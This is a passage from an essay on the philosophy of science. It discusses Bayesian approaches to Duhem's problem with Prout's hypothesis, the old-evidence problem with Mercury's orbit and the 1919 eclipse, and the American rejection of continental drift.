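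The last two rows roughly model Stas. He began with great confidence in Prout's hypothesis, and as his methods improved he had more and more reason to trust the measurements. A chemist with a prior of 0.9 for the hypothesis and 0.99 for the measurements should give up the hypothesis.

### Why Newton's theory was safer

Howson and Urbach borrowed their method from Jon Dorling, who had applied it to the part of the Moon's apparent acceleration that gravity doesn't explain. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were negligible. With priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption, Dorling calculated posteriors of 0.897 and 0.003.

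The theory survived mainly because its rivals couldn't explain the Moon's motion either. Dorling estimates that only about a fiftieth of the probability astronomers gave to rival theories went to ones that predicted an effect of the right size. He shows that the theory's higher initial probability was a minor factor. Even if the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the posteriors are 0.56 and 0.067, so the evidence still counts mainly against the assumption.

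Prout's hypothesis didn't have this protection, because anyone who denied that atomic weights were whole numbers expected fractions. In Howson and Urbach's figures, the measured value is half as probable if Prout was wrong as if he was right and the measurements were unreliable. For Newton's theory, the corresponding ratio was a fiftieth. When people trust the auxiliary assumption enough to give it a prior of 0.98, the Moon's motion would only halve the odds on Newton's theory, but the chlorine measurement would divide the odds on Prout's by 25. This fits the history well, since better measurements eventually defeated Prout's hypothesis, while Newton's theory survived better calculations of the Moon's motion.

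### Were the numbers chosen to fit?

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, compares these calculations to homework problems. The philosopher already knows which hypothesis the scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that give the same answer. Swapping the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary assumption moves the blame from one to the other. Duhem wanted to know which hypothesis was actually at fault, and Mayo thinks the Bayesian only replaces this question with the problem of justifying the probabilities. She objects in particular to Howson and Urbach's claim that such examples show the Bayesian model to be "essentially correct".

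The prior of 0.9 for Prout's hypothesis looks suspicious. It fits Thomson, but not Berzelius, who knew the measurements just as well. *The Duhem Problem* criticises Howson and Urbach for not lowering their prior even though they knew that Stas had rejected the hypothesis. The criticism is slightly unfair, because Howson and Urbach were reconstructing what early supporters thought, and Stas's verdict came 45 years later. But continental chemists had been sceptical from the start, and a calculation that begins with the supporters' confidence can't show that the supporters were right.

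A Bayesian can use the tables to separate two disagreements that were easy to confuse in the 1820s, over how plausible whole-number atomic weights were and over how far to trust the balances. The tables also show which evidence would bring the two sides together. While the prior probability that the measurements were reliable was 0.6, a committed supporter and a committed opponent could both make reasonable use of the same result. Once chemists had good reason to raise that prior to 0.99, Prout's supporters had difficulty defending his hypothesis.

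With these likelihoods, the result counts against Prout's hypothesis whenever the measurements are more likely to be reliable than not, whatever prior the hypothesis is given.

This reply shows that the calculation is useful, but it doesn't answer Mayo's further objection that lacking evidence for an assumption is different from having evidence against it. On Howson and Urbach's figures, chemists should have been about 93 per cent sure that the measurements were unreliable, though nobody had found anything wrong with them. In Mayo's view, scientists can reject an auxiliary assumption only after a severe test, one that would probably detect an error if there was one and probably wouldn't indicate one otherwise. Until then, they should say that they don't know where the fault lies.

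Chemists did more or less what Mayo recommends. To settle the matter, Turner, Marignac and Stas purified their silver, tried other compounds and looked for sources of error, rather than examining their degrees of belief. A Bayesian can describe this work as a way of finding better probabilities, but that doesn't explain how to design the experiments. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses (2010)* argues that Popper's followers can also test auxiliary assumptions and use the results to decide what to blame. This counts against Howson and Urbach's claim that non-probabilistic accounts have no way to deal with the problem.

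### Strevens's shortcut

The 0.02 and 0.01 in the chlorine calculation are as hard to justify as the priors. In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a treatment of Duhem's problem that avoids them. Whatever else a failed prediction shows, it shows that the theory T and the auxiliary assumption A aren't both true. Strevens calculated the effect of learning only that. If T and A are independent, the new probability of the theory is

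P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T)P(A))

With priors of 0.9 and 0.6, this gives posterior probabilities of 0.78 for Prout's hypothesis and 0.13 for the measurements. The formula implies that the less probable of the two always falls by a larger proportion.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification was much stronger than it appeared. Chemists learned that chlorine's weight had been measured as 35.83, which is more specific than learning that Prout's hypothesis and reliable measurements couldn't both be right. That number may be more probable on one of the remaining possibilities than on another. Strevens replied that they had misunderstood his strategy. He had isolated the effect of refuting the combination, without claiming that the rest of the evidence's effect was negligible.

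The reply answers the charge of a mistake, but the chlorine case shows how much the omitted part can matter. With a prior of 0.5 for Prout's hypothesis, Strevens's formula gives posterior probabilities of 0.29 for the hypothesis and 0.43 for the measurements. Howson and Urbach's likelihoods reverse the order, giving 0.44 and 0.33. The difference comes entirely from their assumption that a value like 35.83 is twice as probable if Prout was right and the measurements were unreliable as it is if Prout was wrong. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two approaches and prefers Dorling's. Strevens's formula is still a good check on Dorling's approach, because if the two give different verdicts, the verdict depends on the assumed likelihoods, which then need to be defended.

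### Where priors come from

Subjective Bayesians allow any priors that obey the rules of probability. Objective Bayesians want rules that would give everyone with the same information the same priors, and the obvious rule is to treat all possibilities as equally probable. Carnap had already found that the answer depends on how one counts the possibilities, and the same problem arises with atomic weights. Suppose we know only that an atom weighs between one and three times as much as a hydrogen atom. If every weight in that range is equally probable, there is a 50 per cent chance that it weighs less than two. But we could equally well ask how many such atoms there are in a gram. If every number in the corresponding range is equally probable, the chance that the atom weighs less than two is 75 per cent. Bayesians have more sophisticated rules, but none that they all accept.

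The independence of the two priors is also doubtful. *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists trusted Prout's hypothesis because many measured weights were close to whole numbers, and that those weights came from much the same methods as the weight of chlorine. Anyone who decides the methods are bad should therefore also have less confidence in the hypothesis. Suppose a chemist would give the hypothesis a probability of 0.95 if the measurements were reliable but only 0.5 if they weren't. If the probability that they are reliable is 0.6, the hypothesis starts at 0.77. The chlorine result then reduces it to 0.63, multiplying the odds by about 0.5 rather than 0.8. The result still counts mainly against the measurements, but it now also lowers confidence in Prout's hypothesis considerably.

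Some of the confidence in Prout's hypothesis didn't come from measurements. According to Le Moyne College, a belief that nature was simple led some scientists to think there were too many elements for all to be fundamental. Stas also saw that Prout's idea led to the unity of matter. So a high prior for Prout's hypothesis could include a belief about what the world is like, and standard empiricists are wary of such beliefs. But Stas started with this belief and gave it up because of his experiments, which standard empiricism allows.

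### Theories nobody has thought of

To apply Bayes' theorem to Prout's hypothesis, one needs the probability of the measured value if the hypothesis is false. But the claim that Prout was wrong, which Bayesians call the catch-all hypothesis, covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, and its likelihood is an average over all of them. Perrin's case for atoms had the same weakness.

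The philosopher Abner Shimony advised giving fairly low priors to the hypotheses under discussion, to leave plenty of probability for the catch-all. Mayo notes that Dorling's prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves the catch-all only 0.1, and Howson and Urbach leave it the same amount for Prout's hypothesis. Shimony's advice protects scientists from overconfidence, but it doesn't give the catch-all a likelihood. Dorling says that his estimate of one-fiftieth allows for unknown rivals, but he doesn't explain how anyone could know what those rivals would predict.

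Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists should compare only the theories they have, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio of two theories' probabilities. But this ratio shows only that one theory is better supported than another, not that it is probable enough to accept. Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that this limit matters in practice, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories their successors accepted on the same evidence.

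In the case of chlorine, the missing theory wasn't even in the catch-all. Howson and Urbach give the measured value a probability of zero if Prout was right and the measurements were reliable. This follows only if all chlorine atoms weigh the same, which nearly everyone assumed but nobody listed as an assumption. The measurements turned out to be reliable enough, and every chlorine atom does weigh close to a whole number, though not exactly a whole multiple of hydrogen's weight. The one case the calculation had ruled out was therefore the closest to the truth, and no further evidence could have raised its probability from zero. A chemist in 1860 could have guarded against this only by keeping some probability for explanations nobody had yet proposed. Marignac came close to doing so when he accepted Stas's measurements but still declined to call Prout's law an illusion.

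## Mercury's orbit and the 1919 eclipse: does it matter when evidence was known?

While astronomers searched for Vulcan, the true explanation of Mercury's orbit was another theory that nobody had thought of. Albert Einstein found it in November 1915. In general relativity, a planet's perihelion moves forward on each orbit by an angle of

6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²]

where M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is the planet's mean distance from the Sun and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, give the observed value at the time as 45, with an uncertainty of 5. Einstein could not adjust the formula to improve the fit, because G, M and c already had values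 from other work.

Einstein also predicted that the Sun bends starlight. In 1911 he treated light as falling like anything else, which implies that a star seen at the Sun's edge should appear 0.87 arcseconds out of place. Eddington and Dyson, who later tested the prediction, called this the "Newtonian" value. Physics Today's *testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* notes that Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar figure in 1804, from Newtonian physics alone. Einstein's 1915 theory added the curvature of space, which doubled the predicted bending to 1.75 arcseconds.

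Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over half a century when Einstein's theory explained it, but nobody had seen starlight bend before the theory predicted it. The accounts of method disagree about whether this difference matters. In the hypothetico-deductive schema, it makes no difference when evidence was known, so both results get the same kind of credit. Timing is also irrelevant for positivists, who ask whether a theory agrees with observation, and for conventionalists, who ask whether it is convenient. Popper was far more impressed by the light-bending because Einstein had risked being wrong, and Popper later said that this case had led him to falsificationism. On a simple Bayesian reading, Mercury's orbit shouldn't count as support at all, because it was already known.

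### Three telescopes

On 29 May 1919 the Moon covered the Sun in front of the Hyades, a cluster with unusually many bright stars. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two British expeditions to photograph the stars. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil, and Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one to Principe, an island off West Africa. Each party had an astrograph, a telescope that photographs a wide area of sky. The second telescope at Sobral, an auxiliary, had a four-inch lens.

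The astronomers compared their eclipse photographs with photographs of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun was elsewhere, looking for shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre on the glass. Gravity should move the star images away from the Sun, with the largest shifts in those closest to it. A change of focus can also move the images outwards, by enlarging the whole picture, but it moves those furthest from the Sun the most. Astronomers can separate the two effects if they have plenty of sharp images, but when the images are few or blurred, a small error in the picture's scale causes a large error in the measured bending.

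Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, reported a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds from the four-inch lens, based on seven plates showing seven stars each. Clouds at Principe left Eddington with two usable plates showing five stars each, which gave 1.61. The probable errors were 0.12 and 0.30, equivalent to standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.45. Sixteen plates from the Sobral astrograph gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The three astronomers gave this result little weight and concluded that Einstein was right.

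### The rejected plates

Earman and Glymour (1980), in *Relativity and Eclipses*, argued that the rejected plates deserved about as much weight as those from Principe. They said that Dyson and Eddington "threw out a good part of the data and ignored the discrepancies", and blamed Eddington's bias. Eddington was certainly biased, since he already believed the theory and, as a pacifist, hoped that a British test of a German's theory would help reconcile scientists after the war. Later writers turned this criticism into a charge of faking.

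In *Not Only Because of Theory*, Kennefick (2007) uses letters and worksheets to show that Eddington almost certainly didn't make the decision. Dyson's staff at Greenwich measured the Sobral plates, and Eddington seems to have learned the four-inch result from a letter. Dyson was sceptical of relativity and wrote afterwards that the result was "contrary to my expectations". In a draft of the report, Dyson averaged the two Sobral results and got 1.83, very close to Einstein's prediction. Eddington asked him to remove the average because he thought it arbitrary, and he particularly disliked that it brought the mean "so near the truth". The phrase shows that Eddington believed Einstein's prediction, but someone rigging the result would hardly have objected to an average that supported it.

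The order of events also helps the defence. The observers at Sobral noticed that the astrograph had lost focus during the eclipse, and Dyson mentioned the problem at a meeting in June. Greenwich didn't start measuring the plates until September, so there was reason to distrust them before anyone knew what they would show. The report also discloses that 0.93 depends on an assumption about the scale. If the Sun's heat blurred the pictures without enlarging them, the same plates give 1.52.

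In 1979 Geoffrey Harvey published new measurements of the surviving Sobral plates, made with a modern machine. The four-inch plates gave 1.90 ± 0.11 and the astrograph plates 1.55 ± 0.34. The new measurements used both directions on the blurred plates, whereas Dyson's staff had used only one, which made it easier to separate a change of scale from the bending. The result suggests that Dyson was right to distrust the 0.93, though nobody in 1919 could have appealed to it.

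Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found a statistical mistake in the original charge. Earman and Glymour had given the rejected result an uncertainty of 0.48 arcseconds, about the same as the result from Principe. But 0.48 was the scatter among individual measurements, while the Principe figure was Eddington's estimate of the total uncertainty in his average. The scatter at Principe was only 0.22. Correcting the mistake removes the argument for giving the two results equal weight, but it doesn't show how uncertain the rejected result was. The report gave no figure, and the astronomers' own estimates differed. Crommelin put the probable error at about 0.3 arcseconds and also suspected a systematic error, while Eddington wrote to Dyson that he thought the probable error was below 0.1.

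Schindler rejected this defence in 2013, writing that Kennefick's arguments were "simply ineffective" against Earman and Glymour. Kennefick's arguments also leave a difficulty about Principe, where Eddington had so few stars that, to get a result, he took the scale of his pictures from photographs of a different part of the sky. He admitted that he had considered this too risky before the eclipse, and that he changed his mind because the temperature on the island hardly varied. That was a reasonable argument, but he made it after the clouds had left him little choice.

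### What each set of plates was worth

A Bayes factor shows how much these choices mattered. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a measured value x favours Einstein's prediction over the Newtonian one by a factor of

exp{[(x − 0.87)² − (x − 1.75)²] / 2s²}

For Principe, x is 1.61 and s is 0.45, so the factor is exp(1.30), or about 3.7. An astronomer who began with a probability of 0.1 for Einstein's value and 0.9 for the Newtonian one would have ended with 0.29 and 0.71. The table gives the factor for each set of plates, using Earman and Glymour's 0.48 for the rejected ones.

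| Plates | Bending (arcseconds) | Bayes factor for Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| Principe | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 3.7 |
| Sobral four-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 80 million |
| Sobral four-inch, if the error was twice as large | 1.98 ± 0.36 | 95 |
| Sobral astrograph, as reported | 0.93 ± 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Sobral astrograph, if the scale didn't change | 1.52 ± 0.48 | 2.2 |
| Sobral astrograph, remeasured | 1.55 ± 0.34 | 6.2 |

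The Principe plates and the rejected plates would have almost cancelled each other out without the four-inch lens. Once its plates are included, the rejected plates make little difference, unless their error was as small as Eddington thought. The figure of 80 million is too high to take literally, because it assumes that the bell curve holds six standard deviations out and that the instrument had no hidden fault. But even if the astronomers had underestimated the error by half, the four-inch plates alone would raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.91. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) complains that people now treat Sobral as an afterthought to Eddington's expedition. On these figures, Sobral's four-inch plates were much stronger evidence than Eddington's plates from Principe.

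The calculation compares only two values, and a third might have been better than either. Erwin Freundlich, Einstein's former assistant, observed an eclipse in Sumatra in 1929 and got about 2.2 arcseconds. *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025) quotes Freundlich's conclusion that the bending was not Newton's and seemed to be greater than Einstein's. Eclipse measurements never became very accurate, but radio telescope measurements finally confirmed Einstein's figure precisely.

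### If everyone already knows the evidence

In the same year as the paper on the eclipse, Glymour published a chapter called "Why I Am Not a Bayesian". It contains what philosophers now call the problem of old evidence. Let H be general relativity and E be the extra motion of Mercury's perihelion. By 1915 astronomers were certain of E, so P(E) was 1. If E is certain, it is also certain on the assumption that H is true, so P(E|H) was 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives

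P(H|E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H)

Mercury's orbit therefore could not have made general relativity more probable. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) quotes Glymour calling this "the absurdity that old evidence cannot confirm new theory". The problem also arises for other theories. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) points out that astronomers knew Kepler's laws long before Newton used them, and that much of Darwin's evidence for natural selection was old too.

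The answer that nobody is ever completely certain of an observation does little to solve the problem. If P(E) is 0.999, learning E can raise a probability of 0.1 only to about 0.1001. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) quotes the philosopher David Christensen, who says that this answer "does not remove the problem's sting".

### Imagining that nobody knew

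Colin Howson proposed that we remove E from our beliefs and ask how probable it would then have been. Suppose a physicist who had never heard of the anomaly gave general relativity a probability of 0.05, and thought that if the theory was false, there was one chance in fifty of finding an extra motion of about 43 arcseconds. Learning about Mercury would then raise the theory's probability to 0.72.

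*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that Bayesians should always have taken P(E|H) to mean the probability that E would have if H were true, whether or not anyone already knows E. On this reading, Glymour's problem is a misunderstanding. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* applies the same approach to whether life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily. It uses the probability that life on Earth had before life began.

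Removing a belief is harder than this suggests. Anyone who knew how fast Mercury's perihelion moves, and how much of that motion the other planets cause, could work out the anomaly by subtraction. Our imaginary physicist must therefore forget one of those figures too, and the probabilities may depend on which. Einstein was also interested in Mercury from early in his search for a theory of gravity, so if nobody had known about the anomaly, there might have been no general relativity to assess. In *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, Fleisher avoids some of these problems by arguing that real people's beliefs are divided into fragments. A physicist who is certain of E in one fragment may still be able to reason from another in which E is uncertain.

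How strongly Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory also depends on what Newtonians were allowed to add to theirs. If we treat the 5 arcseconds of uncertainty as a standard deviation, the observed 45 is more than 10¹⁷ times as probable on Einstein's theory as on Newton's theory with nothing added, which predicts no extra motion. But if Newtonians had said that unseen matter might produce any extra motion from 0 to 100 arcseconds, all equally likely, the factor would drop to about 7. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) replies that astronomers would have detected a planet heavy enough to cause the motion, so Newton's theory with Vulcan added gives the data practically no probability. That is a good argument against a planet, but a weaker one against a cloud of dust whose arrangement nobody knew.

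### Learning that the theory explains the evidence

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely that general relativity entails Mercury's motion. Suppose a physicist is certain of the motion and gives the theory a probability of 0.1. The calculation has an even chance of producing the right figure if the theory is true, and one chance in twenty if it is false. When Einstein's calculation succeeds, the theory's probability rises to 0.53. Van Fraassen's *The Problem of Old Evidence* reports that Richard Jeffrey, who developed the idea, wanted to rename the whole problem "the problem of new explanation".

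This describes November 1915 well, because Einstein had just done the calculation. It requires a change to standard Bayesian theory, in which a rational person is certain of every logical truth and so has nothing to learn from a calculation. It also doesn't explain why physicists today, who have long known both Mercury's motion and the calculation, still regard the motion as evidence.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, no longer require the theory to entail the evidence, only to explain it adequately. They consider four cases: Einstein's theory alone explains Mercury's orbit, only a rival does, both do, or neither does. Their assumptions make Einstein's theory at least as probable in each case where it explains the orbit as in any case where it doesn't. Its average probability must then be higher over the two cases where it explains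 the orbit than over the other two, so learning that it explains the orbit makes it more probable. The proof is sound, but anyone who doubts that explaining old evidence supports a theory will also doubt the assumptions.

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, combines Garber's proposal with Howson's. In his account, a physicist learns that the theory accounts for E, but judges how much this supports the theory as if E were not yet certain. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger*, objects that this changes the question. Einstein was certain about Mercury's orbit throughout November 1915, and the original question was how a calculation could change the mind of someone in that position. Kinney (2019) finds both of the 2015 proposals either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Putting on the Garber Style*, Howson rejects every proposal of Garber's kind and thinks ordinary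 Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution.

Garber and Howson are probably answering different questions. Garber explains why physicists became more confident in general relativity in 1915, and Howson explains why Mercury's orbit is still a reason to believe it. A Bayesian can accept both answers, but neither follows from applying Bayes' theorem to a person's actual beliefs at the time.

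Eva and Hartmann (2019) argue in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that known evidence confirms a theory when we become more confident that no other theory can account for it. This idea fits Mercury particularly well, since it implies that every failed search for Vulcan contributed to the case for Einstein's theory, even though the searches took place years before he proposed it.

### Extra credit for predictions

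Whewell and Popper both wanted theories to predict new facts. Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that somebody who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason for it, and that this reason, rather than the prediction, provides the extra support.

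The main argument for extra credit is that theorists can cheat, perhaps without noticing. *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (2021) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on the fear that a theorist will adjust a theory to fit known facts. Suppose somebody had read the eclipse report and invented a law under which the Sun bends light by exactly 1.98 arcseconds. It would have fitted the four-inch plates better than Einstein's theory, by a Bayes factor of 2.3, and nobody should have believed it. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success* describes this as a risk of overfitting. We can tailor a theory only to data we have seen, and a theory tailored this way can also fit the accidental errors in those data, so we overestimate how probable it makes such data.

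But there are other ways to rule out tailoring. LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* imagines a Dr. Bad, who rigs a theory of gravity to give the right orbit for Mercury. Asking for a prediction would expose the rigging, but reading the theory might too, because the rigging makes it longer. Einstein's equations are too short to have a fact about Mercury built into them.

The philosopher John Worrall thinks dates matter only as a rough guide to how somebody built a theory. In his view, a fact gives a theory a stronger kind of support if the theorist didn't need the fact to construct it, even if everyone had known the fact for a century. Asaph Hall chose his exponent of 2.00000016 to fit Mercury's orbit, so the orbit can't support his exponent in this way, but it can support general relativity, which had no such number to choose.

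Scholars disagree about whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to develop general relativity. Elie Zahar, a follower of Lakatos, argued that the orbit was not part of the problem Einstein set out to solve. Earman and Glymour then found a 1915 letter from Einstein to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, which strongly suggests that he used Mercury to choose between possible field equations. Howson maintains that Mercury played no part in building the theory.

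Even if Einstein used Mercury in this way, he used it to reject candidate theories, not to adjust a parameter. Such filtering weakens the evidence only if there were many candidates. If each false theory has one chance in fifty of giving the right motion by luck, the chance that at least one of ten will do so is 18 per cent. But Einstein tried far fewer than ten. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory and got only 18 arcseconds, yet he kept working on that version for two more years.

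### What physicists thought at the time

Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, looked at what scientists wrote about the two tests. In the first two or three years after the eclipse, most physicists who published comments gave light-bending and Mercury equal weight. Those who preferred light-bending did so because they thought the data were more definite. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury as the stronger evidence because the measurements were better and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory.

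In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who explicitly said that light-bending was better evidence because Einstein had predicted it. Brush also mentions an astronomer, Donald Menzel, who said much the same in 1929. He admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, since the two tests differed in more than their dates. Physicists may also have given credit for novelty without saying so. Still, if novelty had mattered to them as much as it did to Popper, more would probably have mentioned it.

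Brush even thinks that light-bending was less secure evidence at first because it was new. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit in Newtonian terms and had found only implausible, ad hoc assumptions. Hardly anyone had tried to explain the bending of light, so in 1919 someone might still have found a better explanation within a few months. It took about ten years before the astronomer Robert Trumpler could plausibly write that no other theory accounted for the measurements.

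The prediction did make physicists pay attention to a difficult theory that contradicted Newton, which many would otherwise have ignored. Some astronomers measured the bending only because Einstein had predicted it. But knowing the predicted answer can also influence observers. Einstein's third prediction was that gravity should slightly redden sunlight. The American astronomer Charles St. John had looked for this effect and reported that it was missing. According to the eclipse report, Einstein's theory would need considerable changes if St. John was right. Kennefick says the success of the eclipse result prompted St. John to reverse his verdict. Physicists didn't measure the reddening reliably until the 1960s.

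## Continental drift: how geologists with different standards came to agree

When American geologists argued in the 1920s about whether continents move, they openly appealed to rules of method, which physicists who compared Mercury's orbit with the eclipse seldom did. Many geologists rejected the idea partly because they thought its author had done science the wrong way. In the mid-1960s the profession accepted a new version of it, "almost literally overnight" in the words of *What kind of revolution occurred in geology*.

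### Wegener's evidence

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that today's continents are fragments of a single landmass that broke up and drifted apart. He set out the case in a book in 1915.

Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes the theory that Alfred Wegener hoped to replace. Geologists had thought that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that its crust wrinkled into mountains like the skin of a drying apple. By the early twentieth century, evidence was mounting against this theory. The folded rocks of the Alps and the Appalachians showed hundreds of miles of compression, far more than cooling could produce, and physicists had found that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Gravity measurements also showed that mountains float on denser material below, a balance known as isostasy. Geologists had explained why similar fossil species appeared in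 Africa, India and South America by supposing that land once connected these places and later sank to become ocean floor. But land that floats on denser material can't easily sink. Wegener agreed that the continents had once been connected, but proposed that they had since moved apart.

The coasts of South America and Africa look as though they once fitted together. Fossils of the reptile *Mesosaurus* and the *Glossopteris* group of plants are found on both sides of the ocean, and some rock formations seem to continue across it. Wegener compared this evidence to matching the edges of a torn newspaper and finding that the lines of print run across the tear.

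According to *Fixists vs. Mobilists*, a history that openly takes his side, his best evidence came from ancient climates. Around 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. The deposits they left in India come as close as 17 degrees to the equator, and the ice carried some boulders 750 miles north, away from the equator. Arthur Coleman, a Canadian expert on glaciers, pointed out in 1926 that an ice sheet on low ground spreads in all directions from its thickest part. If the Indian ice sheet had reached as far south as it did north, it would have touched the equator. At the same time, tropical plants were turning into coal in Europe and North America. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit showed that if the southern continents had once lain together, all the glaciated regions would fit between the South Pole and the 45th parallel.

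In 1924 Wegener and the climatologist Wladimir Köppen plotted this evidence on maps of the reassembled continents. They used coal to find the wet tropics, salt and gypsum to find the deserts, and scratched rock to find the polar ice. The equator they inferred from the coal was about 90 degrees from the pole they inferred from the ice, as it should be. They had some freedom in arranging the continents, but the agreement was still a real check, because the two positions came from different kinds of rock.

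Wegener also thought astronomers could detect a continent moving. Measurements of Greenland's position suggested that it was moving away from Europe at ten metres a year, but Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* notes that this figure was far too high.

### An evening in New York

On 15 November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists discussed drift at a meeting in New York. Willem van der Gracht, the Dutch oil geologist who convened the session, favoured the theory and wanted his American colleagues to consider it seriously. Wegener did not attend, though some histories say he did. In 1928 the association published fifteen papers as *Theory of Continental Drift*, by van Waterschoot van der Gracht, Willis and colleagues. Historians often treat the meeting as the point when Americans turned against Wegener. *American Intransigence* disputes this because Americans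 had already been debating drift for years. It also argues that the papers were not strong enough to justify rejecting every form of drift.

Some of the objections were reasonable. The palaeontologist Charles Schuchert argued that if the continents had been joined, they should have shared 50 to 75 per cent of their marine species, but he found only about 5 per cent in common. Chester Longwell showed that Australia fits rather well into the Arabian Sea, where nobody thought it had ever been, so a good fit could be an accident. Other objections were poor. Schuchert repeated a claim that the mountains of Argentina and South Africa would miss each other by 1,200 miles, although his own globe showed a gap of at most 350. He also called it a "crushing blow" that a belt of thick sediments in Brazil did not continue into Africa, but geologists later found the continuation.

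In his own paper, Wegener told American geologists how they could refute him. His maps placed parts of North America only 10 to 20 degrees from the equator at the time of the southern ice sheets, yet American geologists had reported glacial deposits of about that age near Boston and elsewhere. He admitted that if any of these were truly glacial, they would flatly contradict his account of ancient climates. He predicted that further work would resolve the conflict, and it did, in his favour. By identifying evidence that would count against his theory, Wegener did what Popper asks of scientists. But Bailey Willis, a geologist at Stanford, wrote that Wegener's book seemed to be the work of "an advocate rather than … an impartial investigator", and several other critics said much the same.

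### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses

Oreskes takes these complaints about method seriously. She argues that Americans believed good science was inductive and modest, stayed close to the facts, and weighed several explanations at once. To them, Wegener seemed to have started with one grand idea and then searched for support. The seismologist Harry Fielding Reid expressed this view in a 1922 review of Wegener's book, writing that science advances by comparing observations and taking a short step back to their cause, "not by first guessing at the cause and then deducing the ...". Reid was using the inductivist's rule to dismiss a hypothetico-deductive theory.

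The geologist Thomas Chamberlin gave a famous statement of the American ideal in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture he delivered in 1889 and published the next year. He warned that researchers grow fond of their own explanations as parents do of a child. They linger over the facts that fit and neglect the others, until the theory dominates their thinking. His remedy was to develop several hypotheses at once, so that none became a favourite. In his example, the Great Lakes, some geologists said that glaciers had scooped out the lake basins, others that the basins were old river valleys with blocked outlets, and others that the crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought all three were partly right and that the task was to work out how much each had contributed, a question that a geologist committed to glaciers would never have asked.

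The lecture gives no grounds for dismissing drift. Chamberlin did say "First full facts, then interpretations", but he also complained that a ban on theorising had made science lifeless, and he wanted investigators to develop every tenable hypothesis. By that rule, an American who found Wegener too partial should have added drift to the family of hypotheses and worked on it alongside its rivals. The critics objected to Wegener for breaking the method, but they didn't follow it themselves. At the symposium, Chamberlin's son Rollin, also a geologist, dismissed drift by repeating a remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting "everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

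Oreskes gives two further reasons, both concerning what Americans already believed. One is that they accepted John Pratt's version of isostasy. Pratt had suggested that mountains stand high because their rock is lighter, while George Airy had suggested that the crust is thicker there. Two American surveyors, John Hayford and William Bowie, used Pratt's version to calculate the effects of isostasy across the United States with great precision. Their success was evidence that the crust floats, but Americans came to treat it as evidence for Pratt's version in particular. Moving continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in places, which contradicts that version. This is Duhem's problem again, because the contradiction did not show whether drift or Pratt's version was wrong, and the Americans rejected drift.

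The other was uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists should interpret the past through processes they can see today. Geologists inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical latitudes had always had tropical animals. That assumption could fail if the continents had been arranged differently.

### Was the trouble a missing mechanism?

Textbooks usually give a simpler explanation for the rejection, which is that nobody knew what could push a continent. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, quotes a modern version, which adds that geologists lacked the techniques to test drift rigorously. Wegener was tentative about what caused drift.

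Oreskes calls the explanation false, because geologists proposed several mechanisms in the 1920s. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, in Dublin, thought that radioactive heat builds up until the layer below the continents melts, which lets small forces move them for a while. Arthur Holmes, in Britain, proposed that the same heat drives slow currents in the solid rock of the mantle. These currents rise beneath the ocean ridges, sink at the deep trenches and carry the continents along. Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause, and his idea is close to the modern one, but it made little difference in America.

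"False" is too strong, though, because Coleman wrote that his main doubt was whether continents could physically travel thousands of miles, and Longwell complained that the known horizontal forces were tiny. The objection also came from Britain, where Harold Jeffreys thought the Earth too strong for drift and never accepted it, though he lived until 1989. He and others were right that continents can't plough through the ocean floor, as Wegener pictured them doing.

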